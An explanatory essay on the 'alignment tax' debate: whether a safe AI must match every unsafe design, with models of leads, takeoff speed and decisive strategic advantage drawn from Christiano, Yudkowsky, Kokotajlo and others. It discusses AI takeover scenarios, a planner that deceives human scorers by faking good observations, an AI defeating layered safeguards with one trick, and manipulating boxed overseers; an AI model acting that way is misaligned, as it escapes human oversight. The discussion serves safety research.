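# Must a safe AI match every unsafe design, or is an advantage in a few key domains enough?

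## What it means for a safe AI to be competitive, and why it might not have to be

An AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its users, or humanity, want and pursues no conflicting goals of its own. ("Friendly AI" is an older term for much the same thing.) AI safety researchers worry that developers will instead build very capable systems with goals that nobody intended, and that such systems could end up with most of the power in the world. One response is to work out how to build aligned systems. But an aligned system is usually at some disadvantage, because it may take longer to build, need more computing power or human checking, or do less. If other people keep building cheaper and more capable unaligned systems, having an aligned one may not help very much. Researchers disagree about how good the aligned system must be. Some think it must roughly match every rival at every task,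 while others think it need only be good enough in the few domains that determine who controls the outcome.

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had a short exchange about this on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Christiano later led alignment research at OpenAI.

### Where to set the bar

In Arbital's *Relevant limited AI*, Yudkowsky posed the open problem of describing an AI whose thinking is constrained enough to make it much safer than an unrestricted one, but which can still do some task useful enough to prevent a catastrophe. His example of a failure is a "Provability Oracle", which produces only formal proofs of theorems that people give it. A simple program checks each proof, reports 1 if it is valid and 0 if it is not, and then discards it, so people see only the 1 or 0. Such a machine might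 well be safe, but nobody has a plan for saving the world using only knowledge of which theorems have proofs. Declaring that humanity should build only Provability Oracles would not help either, because humanity cannot coordinate well enough to stick to one kind of AI indefinitely.

Yudkowsky judges a safe AI by whether it helps solve a larger problem, the "value achievement dilemma" of how to get from the present to a good long-run future, through AI or any other means. According to *Value achievement dilemma*, a proposal counts as an answer only if its success would leave a clear path to that future. An AI aligned only for a narrow task could still change the situation, for example by preventing later AI projects from causing destruction, and it would not have to match those projects at anything else.

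Christiano commented that he normally found Yudkowsky's standards for safety too high, but that here they could be much higher. He wrote that a safe AI that costs ten times as much as an unsafe one for the same work may be useful, but it does not resolve the dilemma unless very good coordination keeps people from deploying the unsafe one. He would therefore ask that a safe system be almost as effective in the world as the best unsafe system the same technology allows, including at gaining resources, making goods and influencing politics. He thought this was much more important than ensuring that a system would stay safe if it suddenly became infinitely powerful.

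Christiano also traced the disagreement to takeoff speed, which is how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a post about draft research for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes two alternatives: very capable AI arrives as "a bolt from the blue", or AI that is nearly as capable exists many years earlier. A fast takeoff, which safety researchers usually treat as the pessimistic assumption, may be the optimistic one here, because a developer who is slightly ahead could soon be far ahead and could then get by with an inefficient design. Christiano suggested that someone who wants to plan for the worst should assume an intelligence explosion where one would be inconvenient, and be equally pessimistic about how large a gap in efficiency is tolerable. Yudkowsky granted that his definition seemed sensitive to beliefs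 about takeoff and said he would flag the dependency, but he did not adopt the higher bar.

### What a gap costs

An AI is competitive if it is nearly as cheap and effective as any other AI, safe or unsafe, that anyone could build with the same technology. In Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, Christiano uses the word "efficient" for this and puts rough numbers on it. A safe AI that costs ten times as much as the best system for the same task is 10% efficient. He measures safety separately, as the share of a system's output that goes to the user rather than to other ends the system pursues.

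A user may get more from an unsafe AI than from a safe but inefficient one. Suppose an AI is fully efficient but only half safe, so its user keeps half of what it could produce. A perfectly safe AI with 90% efficiency gives the user more than that, but one with 10% efficiency gives only a fifth as much as the half-safe one. A user who cares only about their own returns will pick the half-safe AI over the 10% one, and half of its output will then go to ends that nobody chose. Christiano adds that some people may share the unsafe system's values, or trade with someone who does.

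This problem compounds over time. Christiano estimates that a tenfold productivity advantage in today's world would multiply the relative influence of unsafe investments by 30 to 1,000 times per decade, depending on whether one starts from average economic growth or from the returns on other capital. He does not show his calculation, but a simple growth model roughly reproduces it. If ordinary resources grow at 4% a year and unsafe ones at ten times that rate, the ratio between them rises about 37-fold in ten years. With a base rate of 7.5%, it rises about 850-fold. If unsafe investments grow only a tenth faster than safe ones, the same calculation gives them a relative gain of 4% to 8% over the whole decade. The weak point is the assumption that growth rises in proportion to productivity. An AI that does a job at a tenth of the cost does not make capital grow ten times as fast if energy,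 land or customers are the bottleneck. Still, the results for the two advantages are so far apart that they would differ clearly even if productivity had a much weaker effect on growth.

This is why Christiano thinks society has a good chance of handling a 10% gap but is pretty unlikely to handle a tenfold one. He expects informal cooperation to cover small gaps, because researchers would rather work on projects they see as good for people. Large gaps would call for something like international control of unsafe AI, and he compares the prospects of that with nuclear disarmament. Research that raises safe AI from 10% to 90% efficiency is therefore worth more than research that raises it from 1% to 10%. The last 10% does not matter a great deal, so the higher bar he argued for does not require exact parity.

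Most later writers discuss the gap as the "alignment tax". *Alignment Tax*, an Alignment Forum glossary entry, defines this as the extra developer time, computing power and money needed to make an AI aligned, plus any performance lost in the process. If there is no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. At the maximum tax, alignment makes the system useless, so the choice is between an unaligned AI and none. Christiano sees two approaches to the cases between these extremes: find the will to accept the tax, or do research that lowers it.

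In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two standards of competitiveness. "Fully competitive safety" means that a careful developer can keep pace with even extremely incautious ones, all the way up to the most powerful AI possible. "Adequately competitive safety" means only that the safety tax is low enough to keep AIs from seizing control, given the competitors who actually exist. Carlsmith thinks the weaker standard is enough, and it is hard to disagree, since he defines it by the result. But it doesn't specify how low the tax must be, because that depends on the competitors. A tenfold tax might be low enough if rivals are years behind, while even a 20% tax might be too high if a reckless rival is equally advanced.

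### The ways to manage without parity

If developers know how to build an aligned AI that matches every alternative, they need little coordination, because nobody gives anything up by using it. Such an AI is the goal of Christiano's research programme.

If a safe AI falls short, something else has to keep the more effective unsafe designs from doing harm. One possibility is that people don't use them. Mainstream developers might voluntarily adopt the safe design or method, leaving few unsafe rivals (conversion), or agreements and laws might keep developers from using the more effective design (coordination). Conversion is somewhat plausible because, as Carlsmith points out, almost any developer has reason not to lose control of its own AI. Better information about the risk and freely shared safety techniques could therefore make an incautious developer more careful.

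The other possibility is that some people do use the unsafe designs, but the holder of the aligned AI is strong enough to stop or withstand them. The AI can then be mediocre at most things, as long as it excels in key domains, which are fields such as hacking, weapons or AI research where superiority could decide the wider contest. One example is MIRI's idea of a "pivotal act", a single action with a limited AI that prevents anyone from later building a catastrophic one. The Provability Oracle fails because nobody knows how to use its superhuman ability to prove theorems to gain that kind of strength.

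The extreme version of this route is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder overrule all rivals and take control of the world. According to the glossary entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, what counts as such a lead depends on the circumstances, so a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry also suggests that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it. The holder of a safe AI may therefore not need to rule anybody, but it does need to protect people from rivals who could wreck the world even if they could never rule it.

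These routes can overlap, and Christiano counts a single careful project with a long lead as a form of coordination. But they require different things of the AI. A design should be cheap and convenient if it has to win over the whole industry, but it can be expensive and awkward if it has to hold off the industry's worst members, provided it is very good at a few things and is ready in time.

### Performance, cost and date

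"Competitive" thus covers several properties, and an AI can have one without the others. In *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, then writing for the research group AI Impacts, distinguishes performance (how well the system does the relevant tasks), cost (how expensive it is to build and run) and date (how soon it can exist). Which of them matters depends on the contest, and he sketches three contests.

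In the scenario called FOOM, an AI that reaches a certain level improves itself very rapidly inside one laboratory, and whoever benefits gains a decisive strategic advantage. Timing matters far more than cost or performance, so a project that takes 100 days longer loses even if its system is twice as capable at half the price. In Gradual Economic Takeover, billions of AI agents come to dominate the economy over several decades, and nobody holds most of the power. The most popular designs shape the future, so cost and performance are important, and a late start hardly matters. In Final Conflict, powerful factions spend almost a decade on propaganda, coalition-building and cold warfare. A poorer faction with better strategic advice can beat a richer one, so performance is decisive and cost matters little.

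Kokotajlo then rates three approaches to safety. He called these 2020 ratings "hot takes", but they show how the distinctions work.

| Approach | Date | Cost | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value learning: train state-of-the-art AIs to have human values | Poor | Fairly good | Very good |
| Iterated distillation and amplification: train AIs to imitate humans, then scale them up | Decent | Weaker | Weaker |
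| Impact regularisation: modify AIs so that they avoid large effects on the world | Fairly good | Good | Depends on the contest |

Value learning suits the gradual scenario, where there is time to get it right. Iterated distillation and amplification costs more and performs worse than its competitors, but this need not rule it out in FOOM, because it is good enough to cross the threshold and the first project to get close could probably raise the money for it. An AI that avoids large effects could do ordinary work in a growing economy, but it would be a very poor adviser to a head of state in the Final Conflict.

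Kokotajlo also had a more pessimistic reason for drawing these distinctions. In any contest between aligned and unaligned AIs, some unaligned ones will do unethical things that the aligned ones will not. If this brings large savings, a long contest over cost and performance will gradually eliminate whatever humans value. A contest decided only by who builds AI first leaves no time for alignment. Kokotajlo therefore hopes for a moderate race between these extremes, in which arriving early helps but does not settle everything.

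### What a lead is worth

A simple model illustrates the dependence on takeoff speed that Yudkowsky conceded. Suppose the best AI's ability doubles at a steady rate, and a follower reaches each level some months later. The leader's ability is then 2^(lead time / doubling time) times the follower's. With a six-month lead, that factor is about 2.8 if ability doubles every four months, and 64 if it doubles every month.

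Suppose the leader's AI is safe but only a tenth as effective as an unsafe AI of the same date. It would have about 28% of its rival's ability in the slower case and more than six times its rival's ability in the faster one. To break even, the leader would need a lead of about thirteen months in the slower case and a little over three months in the faster. Christiano makes the same allowance in the postscript to his Arbital essay, for a takeoff he thought unlikely, in which AI goes from obscurity to radically superhuman in days or weeks. In that case, it might be acceptable for a careful developer to need ten weeks to take over the world where a careless one needed a single week, unless competitors were right behind.

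The tax can also be a delay, which shortens the developer's lead. If the developer uses its whole lead for safety work, its competitors catch up. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, considers a leading company with two to nine months available for safety work, and *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* likewise assumes a responsible leader willing to slow down for several months.

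This is an illustration, not a forecast. "Ability" has no agreed unit, and the tax might slow progress as well as lower output. If a leader starts six months ahead but its ability doubles every five months while the follower's doubles every four, the follower catches up after two years.

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued that a country 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution could have conquered the world, so if AI brings change 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. Kokotajlo likened six months at the height of such a takeoff to 15 to 150 years of the earlier era, but his speed-up gives 5 to 50 years, and the low end falls well short of 30. He later withdrew a central part of the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in clock time.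 Two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart stay three seconds apart as they accelerate, while the distance between them grows. But if most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. The wind stands for discoveries that everyone can use.

In the example above, if the doubling time falls from four months to one and the leader only keeps the same proportional edge, its lead shrinks from six months to six weeks. It is then still ahead by a factor of 2.8, not 64. A fast takeoff helps the leader only if the leader produces much of the progress itself. Kokotajlo guessed that it would probably be enough for one company to be doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

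A 64-fold advantage in ability is not necessarily a 64-fold advantage in power. Commenters discussed this under *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) reading-group post on Bostrom's book. Christiano noted that for a project with a billion-dollar budget, a 10,000-fold rise in productivity would yield only a modest fraction of world output, and a 1,000-fold rise would leave the project smaller than the world's militaries. A 64-fold rise would bring it to 64 billion dollars, though a richer project would need a smaller multiple. Another commenter objected that the project need not outproduce the world if it could gain control of the right small part of it, such as the armies. Others cited the few hundred Spaniards who brought down the Aztec and Inca empires, and got the reply that smallpox and local allies had helped. Christiano answered the objection about armies by saying that AI looks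 better suited to production than to war, and that governments are more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than to let it plunder everyone else. He allowed that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with a completely unprepared world, but he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible.

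## The Singularity Institute's plan to build a Friendly AI first

The Singularity Institute (renamed MIRI around the start of 2013) planned to deal with unsafe rivals by working out the theory of a Friendly AI and then building one before anyone else built an artificial general intelligence (AGI). An AGI is an AI with abilities as broad as a human's. The Institute's researchers expected a very fast takeoff, so they thought the first AGI would probably determine the outcome.

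In early 2013, Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala asked in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* whether the institute could win this race. Fox was not hostile to the project. According to MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014), he was a research associate there when he published a paper on safety engineering for AGI. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute at the time, and Yudkowsky both replied in the post's comments.

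### Whether better theory brings a lead

Fox and Sotala granted that the institute was ahead on safety, since almost nobody else was working on it. But they saw no reason to expect it to be ahead in building AGI. The few AGI designs of the time, such as OpenCog, were big, messy systems that combined many imperfect methods. A team that insists on a theory of safety must finish the theory before it starts building, which gives a head start to teams content with rules of thumb. Fox expected one of those teams to build AGI first.

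People at the institute had told Fox the opposite. They thought that nobody could add safety to a finished AI, so a safety researcher would have to work out the basic architecture. A good architecture would also be useful to anyone who wanted an AGI, safe or not. If every other design rested on mistaken principles, the other teams would succeed only once computers were fast enough for something close to brute force. On this view the alignment tax is negative, because the work needed for safety also makes the AI quicker to build.

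*How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor*, a forum user's question to the institute, quotes a related claim from a talk by Yudkowsky, that most of what one needs for Friendly AI is a rigorous understanding of AGI in general. The questioner pointed out that ordinary AI researchers should then be able to recognise the value of the institute's work, but essentially no academics did. This is fairly good evidence against a general lead, though academics might have overlooked a small group outside the universities even if its work was good.

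Fox and Sotala also doubted that a theory could be implemented unchanged on a real computer. They compared it with AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which its supporters had implemented only as scaled-down toy systems. A practical version of the institute's design would likewise need shortcuts and compromises. These would reduce its supposed speed advantage, and the proof of safety would no longer apply to the system people actually ran.

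Muehlhauser, the institute's director, was asked why anyone should expect its design to have a lead. He replied that they shouldn't and that it probably wouldn't, although the institute could try. That October, in a discussion recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, he said that the fastest route to AGI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms. He thought that a team concerned with safety from the start would build something very different, so he expected the safe design to take longer to build.

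Even a theory that did speed up AI might not help the safe team. One commenter on Fox and Sotala's post suggested that researchers may first need to learn how to build an AI that pursues any goal they give it, and then spend much longer working out which goal to give it. A careless rival who reads the first result can skip the second step. The institute would therefore have to keep its most useful discoveries secret, which would make it harder to persuade other developers to adopt them. Muehlhauser said the institute decided case by case what to keep secret, and that he was about to meet Yudkowsky and others to discuss whether to publish one piece of research.

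### A 10% chance of safety or a 40% chance

Fox and Sotala wanted the institute to spend some effort on imperfect safeguards for imperfect AIs. In their example, the theoretical route has a 10% chance of achieving complete safety, while imperfect safeguards have a 40% chance of achieving 40% safety. If "40% safety" means a 40% chance of a good outcome, the theoretical route has a 10% chance of success and the safeguards have a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4). They did not propose dropping the theoretical work, since people could work on both at once.

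Yudkowsky objected to the 40%. He had seen many safety ideas that their inventors thought might have a 40% chance of working, and he was sure they had no chance. The comparison is quite sensitive to this figure. If the safeguards give a 25% chance of a good outcome, the two routes are equal (0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10), and below 25% the theoretical route is better.

His reason was that a rapidly improving AI would modify itself perhaps a billion times. If each modification has an independent chance *p* of corrupting the AI's goals, the goals survive *N* modifications with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. With a billion modifications and a one-in-a-billion chance of failure at each, the AI has a 63% chance of going wrong. If the chance at each step is one in a hundred million, the overall chance rises to 99.995%. To keep it at 1%, the designers would have to reduce the risk per modification to about one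 in a hundred billion. Yudkowsky concluded that someone who aims for a 40% chance of safety will never examine the design closely enough to discover that the real chance is close to zero.

This calculation assumes the failures are independent and *p* stays the same. Suppose instead that the design has a 60% chance of having a flaw that corrupts the AI's goals, and that the goals are otherwise stable. The total risk is then 60% whether the AI modifies itself ten times or a billion times, which is roughly what must be true for Fox's figure to hold. Or suppose the first modification has a 1% chance of going wrong, but each new version checks its successor better and halves the risk. The risks then add up to less than 2%, however long the process continues.

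One commenter gave a reason to expect something like this, arguing that an intelligent AI would help its designers prevent its goals from drifting, because it would be less likely to achieve its current goals if they changed. Another replied that a sloppily built AI may not have goals in that strong sense. Yudkowsky thought designers should look for methods that remove the independent risk at each step, and that this might be possible because a computer chip is such a predictable environment. His argument therefore shows what a self-modifying AI needs to be safe, but not that only a complete theory can supply it.

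The commenters also disagreed about whether layers of safeguards would fail independently. If an AI has a 50% chance of getting past each of three layers, and the layers fail independently, it gets past all of them 12.5% of the time. If one trick defeats all three, the figure is 50%, and the second and third layers add nothing. One commenter thought an AI smarter than humans would almost certainly find such a trick. The defender of layers replied that this ascribed magical powers to the AI, and that the layers could help in combination even if none of them was reliable. Yudkowsky accepted alarms as a fallback only if the developers would respond to one by abandoning the whole approach. He considered it suicidal to fix the problem and carry on.

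Proofs can be wrong, so they also need a fallback. A commenter who had worked in cryptography mentioned a theorem in a major peer-reviewed journal that turned out to be false when a student tried to implement it for a thesis. Muehlhauser agreed that a complete proof of Friendliness was impossible and expected to need several layers of safety, both technical and social.

The two sides were closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. Fox and Sotala accepted that if the first AGI is certain to improve itself explosively, the theoretical route is worth taking even with a low chance of success, but they weren't certain that it would. Fox remarked that an intuitive estimate of 99% really means 70%. Applied to the claim that a messy AGI would explode immediately, this leaves a 30% chance that safeguards have time to matter, and 30% of 0.16 is about 0.05. That is half of what he gave the theoretical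 route, which is enough to justify working on safeguards alongside the theory. In a slow takeoff, people could also use early AIs to help with safety research.

Developments since then favour Fox on this point. Developers have released a long series of increasingly capable AI systems and have been able to test each one and learn from its failures. But Yudkowsky's argument was about an AI that rewrites itself far faster than people can check it, and the argument would still apply if developers built one.

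### Whether other developers would listen

Fox thought the institute should promote safety to other AGI researchers, who might finish before it did, and give them ideas to use in their own projects. In his summary, the institute considered this "useless" because builders would have to scrap what they had and start again with Friendliness as the first consideration, and practically nobody would be sane enough to do that.

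This was Fox's wording, which Muehlhauser did not accept. He thought the institute should build strong relationships with leading AGI researchers, though he acknowledged that Yudkowsky might disagree. He expected the people who mattered to be those leading the field 10 to 40 years later, probably not those working on AGI in 2013. He also thought it was too early for a large campaign. He doubted that outreach would work on even 10% of the most intelligent AI researchers without clearer arguments and more visible technical progress.

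Another commenter argued that if the safe design is slower, developers who don't care about human survival can ignore any safety add-on they are offered, and better arguments would not solve this problem. Persuading most of the field to adopt the safe design may then not be enough, because the remaining developers would also be the fastest. The safe design's speed matters less if the careful majority can restrain the rest, but nobody in this exchange explained how it would do so.

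In the October conversation, Yudkowsky said he had never held out much hope of approaching some random AGI project at the last minute and giving it results that would make its AI safe. The project that succeeded did not have to be in MIRI's basement, he said, but it would need to have worked with a very high level of concern from the beginning. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, suggested a sliding scale. If safety researchers do more technical work in advance, developers can add the result later. If developers build safety in from the start, less technical work is necessary, but persuading them takes much more outreach. The institute's plan was at the demanding end of this scale but involved little outreach.

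MIRI (2013) announced in April that it would put less effort into public outreach and shift its research to the mathematics of Friendly AI. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) left most public outreach to other organisations and authors. This division of labour made some sense, because few other people would do the mathematics. But the institute was now concentrating on the part of its plan that depended on being first, or on finding a developer willing to start from its theory.

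Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI developer Anthropic, also took part in the October conversation. He doubted that learned components whose inner workings nobody understood would necessarily make an AI dangerous. Yudkowsky was basically content to put a statistical vision system into a Friendly AI. He was much more nervous about learned components that choose actions, especially actions that change the AI itself, and he thought that nobody could fit a Friendly architecture onto a large system that had already been built. Anthropic went on to train large neural networks rather than derive an AI from a theory of Friendliness. Muehlhauser was right that the important people were not yet running AGI projects, but talking to Amodei early did not convert him to the institute's method.

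### Highly reliable agent design

By 2017 MIRI called its theoretical programme "highly reliable agent design". It aimed to describe, completely and from first principles, how an AI should reason and make decisions. One problem was logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts that a machine could deduce in principle but lacks the time to work out. Another was how an AI could trust a successor with far more computing power without simulating it, a version of the earlier worry about self-modification.

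The motive for this work was a concern about where in an AI the planning happens. Designers understand part of a system as an algorithm. In AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, they understand the search through possible moves and the training by self-play, but they can't say in the same detail what the trained network is doing. MIRI worried that the first AIs capable of a pivotal act would be good at long-range planning, and that ordinary development would put this planning in the part nobody understands, where it would probably come with a goal nobody chose. With a theory of good reasoning, designers could put the planning in the part they understand, although they would still have to give it the right goal.

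This argument no longer implies that the safe team would have a general lead. Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser as MIRI's director, expected that developers could build highly capable AI without understanding good reasoning, and said he would be less worried if they couldn't. Every successful developer would have that understanding if powerful AI required it, but since it doesn't, a careless developer can skip the extra work of gaining it.

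Open Philanthropy, which had given MIRI a grant, was sceptical. Its lead on technical AI safety thought there was about a 10% chance that a mature version of this research would significantly help people build aligned AI. He had found no case where a complete set of axioms had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system, and he thought methods based on such axioms might be too demanding for any practical system. He had more hope for training AIs to reason in ways that humans demonstrate or approve of, which suited the machine learning methods developers were already using. He still wanted some of MIRI's work to continue, because he might be wrong and few others would do it.

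Soares replied that basic theory had been useful before, citing the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes. He expected that a careful AGI project would most likely fail either because it never got its AI to work or because its developers saw that the AI was misaligned and couldn't fix it in a reasonable time. Neither failure is itself a catastrophe, but both leave time for a less careful rival to finish, which was Fox's original objection.

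Deep learning then produced the leading AI systems without a theory of this kind. Fox was right that less constrained methods would succeed first, though OpenCog was not the project that succeeded. By then, MIRI had shifted its hopes towards a limited AI for one decisive task. Some researchers still expect the dominant method to change. *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that probably more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance now think mainly about language models, but predicts that superintelligence will come from a different, "brain-like" kind of AI. If so, the success of deep learning does not settle how the last stage of the race will go. The institute's old plan would still require the careful team to discover the new method first and keep it from everyone else until its AI was safe.

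## Paul Christiano's programme to match every unsafe design

Under Christiano's programme, other researchers would go on developing whatever kind of AI works best, and alignment researchers would find ways to turn the results into aligned AI of about the same ability. A careful team would therefore not need to discover the best method first. Safety researchers are only a small share of all AI researchers, so they are unlikely to make the biggest advances in ability. If their aligned AI can't use the most effective technology available, it will probably be far behind.

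Christiano spelled out this aim in 2017, in the comments on a post by Jessica Taylor about his disagreement with MIRI, where she then worked. His main questioner was Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had written about AI risk for years and thought both sides were too optimistic.

### A recipe for each research programme

Wei Dai asked whether Christiano was looking for a transformation that would turn any AI into an equally efficient aligned AI with only a fixed amount of extra work. Dai thought it was obvious that no such transformation exists. Christiano replied that his goal was more modest. He considers a research programme that might yield powerful AI, such as the search for better neural networks and training algorithms to run on larger and larger computers. He wants a recipe that uses the programme's own products, including its hardware, type of model and training algorithms, to build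 an aligned AI that is competitive with whatever the programme would otherwise have produced. The extra work should grow more slowly than the programme does.

Wei Dai had described a single T that works for every A. Christiano needs a recipe for every programme, but the recipes can differ. He suspected that recipes exist for some programmes and not for others.

In Taylor's version of the goal, if an unaligned AI is competent for some reason, researchers should either build an aligned AI that is competent for the same reason or find out why they can't. Suppose the unaligned AI is competent because gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, adjusts it to score well on some measure of competence. The aligned AI should then be competent because gradient descent adjusts it to score well on a combined measure of competence and alignment.

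### How the extra work grows

Christiano first wrote that he wanted a fixed amount of extra work, then said this was too strong a requirement and a sublinear amount would do. Overhead is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the project, so its share of the total keeps shrinking. Suppose aligning a $100 million system costs another $100 million. The table shows what happens to larger projects if the overhead stays fixed, grows with the square root of the project's cost (one kind of sublinear growth), or grows in proportion to it.

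| Cost of the project | Fixed overhead | Square-root overhead | Proportional overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $100 million (100%) | $100 million (100%) | $100 million (100%) |
| $10 billion | $100 million (1%) | $1 billion (10%) | $10 billion (100%) |
| $1 trillion | $100 million (0.01%) | $10 billion (1%) | $1 trillion (100%) |

A method with sublinear overhead can therefore look far too expensive in a small experiment and still be affordable for the largest systems. But the starting level matters too, since a proportional overhead of 1% would be cheaper than the square-root overhead for every project below $1 trillion. Christiano had argued on Arbital that society could probably handle a 10% gap, so a small proportional overhead would be good enough in practice, and the argument doesn't strictly need sublinear overhead.

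Nobody knew how much more work it takes to build an aligned system than an unaligned one. Christiano asked whether it takes 1000% more, 10% more or 0.1% more, and he didn't see why it should be obvious that the answer is nearer 100% than 1%. He thought the overhead of running the system was equally uncertain. He guessed that the overhead is sublinear, but granted that it was also plausible that it isn't.

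One reason for optimism is that people need to check only a small fraction of what an AI does. Suppose a person spends an eight-hour day reviewing a decision that the AI made in one second. If people review one decision in every three million, this adds only about 1% to the AI's working time. Reviewers can also get help from AI systems that are already aligned, so their judgement can improve as those systems do. However, the AI must behave equally well in the decisions that nobody reviews, and there was no practical method for guaranteeing this.

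### The unaligned benchmark

To check whether safe AI can be competitive, Christiano picks a specific AI algorithm that might be unsafe, works out how it could cause trouble, and looks for a safer variant. He calls the original algorithm an unaligned benchmark. The further the safer variant falls short of the benchmark, the more pressure everyone will face to give up on aligned AI and accept the risks of unaligned AI.

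One of his benchmarks is an AI made of three systems trained together. A world model predicts what the AI will observe after a given series of actions. A reward model predicts how highly people would score the result. A planner then searches for actions with high predicted scores, much as the program AlphaZero searches for good chess moves. This design could be very powerful, but people can only score what they see. A good enough planner might find actions that make the observations look excellent while something terrible happens out of view. The networks might also behave badly in situations unlike their training.

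Christiano's safer variant keeps the prediction and the search because the ability comes from them. It replaces the unaided human scorer with a person helped by many copies of an earlier AI, and it adds training on situations chosen to provoke failures. Whether this removes the danger is an open question. To meet the benchmark, the variant has to match the unsafe design's ability, so an AI that was safe because it had no planner would not count.

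Christiano also described a design that he might not be able to match. An AI builds a model of how a person judges translations, then searches for the translation with the highest predicted score. He could not see how to give an aligned AI the advantage this one gains from optimising against a model of a human. He told Wei Dai that this could well be an insurmountable obstruction, in which case his most ambitious goal was impossible.

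### What a proof of failure would be good for

Christiano thinks that almost every technical problem is either solvable or impossible for a good reason. He therefore alternates between proposing solutions and looking for an argument that rules out a whole class of them. If he found one, researchers would know which part of the goal to relax. The argument would also help persuade other people that they need to coordinate, because aligned AI would not win on its merits.

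Wei Dai doubted that anyone would find a clean argument of this kind. He reasoned that efficient aligned AIs almost certainly exist among all possible programs, so there is probably no fundamental reason why people can't build one. He expected aligned AI to take much more time and money, for many messy reasons. He also thought that if somebody proved that one design can't be aligned, AI developers would assume that some other design could be.

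Taylor thought that even the messy outcome would be informative. Within ten years, researchers might have made aligned versions of many algorithms and found each time that the aligned version lacked some source of power. If they also had good reason to think that fixing one gap would always reveal another, that would be close to a fundamental obstruction. Christiano added that it would be enough to show that a particular research programme is dangerous, without proving anything about every possible AI, because its researchers could then switch to a different programme or agree that the danger called for other measures.

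This assumes that developers would act on such a demonstration. Christiano believed that a sufficiently persuasive and accomplished person could probably get AI researchers to agree in advance to restrict access to AI if it proved dangerous. He acknowledged that his research would lose part of its purpose if somebody secured such an agreement.

Another commenter pointed out that nobody had defined an "aligned version" of an algorithm, so researchers might not discover that a recipe had failed until the AI acted against them. Christiano did not think researchers would always need a mathematical theory to rule this out. For example, if a system is intelligent only to the extent that it imitates people, there may be no reason to suspect that it has other goals. He admitted that nobody knew how to build such a system, let alone a competitive one.

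### One good design or all of them

Taylor was fairly optimistic about Christiano's approach, but she noticed that it contained a hidden "for all". Finding one good AI system is far easier than turning every unaligned system into a competitive aligned one. Suppose there are twenty promising ways to build powerful AI, and each has an independent 90% chance of having a recipe for a competitive aligned version. The chance that all twenty have one is 12%. If only three of the twenty ever come into use, the chance that all three have recipes is 73%.

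Christiano's answer was in effect to reduce the number of designs he had to match. He would get technique A working first, then technique B, then the two together, choosing the order by guessing which combinations developers were likely to deploy. He could then ignore most possible designs, but only if he guessed correctly which ones people would build. MIRI's search for a single good design doesn't depend on that guess. As Fox and Sotala had argued, though, that design would have to be finished before those of less careful developers.

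Wei Dai objected that having recipes for research programmes A and B doesn't guarantee a recipe for the two combined. Someone might use the products of both to build a more efficient unaligned AI with no aligned counterpart. He concluded that the only meaningful version of the claim treats all the AI research in the world as one programme. Christiano expected that if he could handle A and B separately, he could usually handle them together, though he agreed that some combinations would cause new problems. Twenty techniques can form 190 pairs and over a million combinations in all, so nobody could work through them one at a time. Christiano conceded that his programme had little chance without new concepts that apply to many cases at once.

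### The cost of human values

Wei Dai also thought that an aligned AI would be more complex than an unaligned one, and therefore harder to design, maintain and protect. The aligned AI would have at its core either a human controller or some elaborate process for working out what people value, while an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has nothing so complicated to defend. Whenever developers improved the aligned AI, they would also have to make sure that they hadn't damaged the part that keeps it aligned.

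Taylor proposed a thought experiment to test how much of this complexity is necessary. An AI puts some people in a secure box with food and housing, gains as much power as it can while keeping the box intact, and after 100 years asks the people what to do next. The plan is deeply unattractive, not least because only the people in the box survive. But to carry it out, the AI does not need a theory of human values, only an understanding of what it means to keep the box secure and to give the people inside control over the AI's resources.

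Wei Dai replied that the box would be an obvious target. A rival AI could try to send the people inside a manipulative message, and it would need to succeed only once. Unlike an AI, the people could not copy themselves, check the copies against each other, or move to hardware that is harder to attack. Christiano thought the box would be about as easy to protect as the AI's own computers, since the AI could refuse to pass any messages to the people inside. He believed the extra risk would be small and would last only until the AI could run accurate simulations of the people.

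The thought experiment weakens the argument from complex values, because an AI that leaves the hard questions to people doesn't have to contain the answers. It does much less to answer the argument from security, because an AI that takes instructions from people has a weak point that the paperclip maker lacks. Neither man offered a way to estimate how many resources it would take to defend that weak point.

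### Waiting for slow humans

Wei Dai's remaining objection was about speed. He expected powerful AIs to face philosophical questions that they must answer quickly, such as how to merge with other AIs into a single agent, or whether a new method of self-improvement would preserve their goals. An aligned AI would have to wait while people thought about these questions. Unaligned AIs could proceed without waiting for people, and would have no reason to join a pact to wait.

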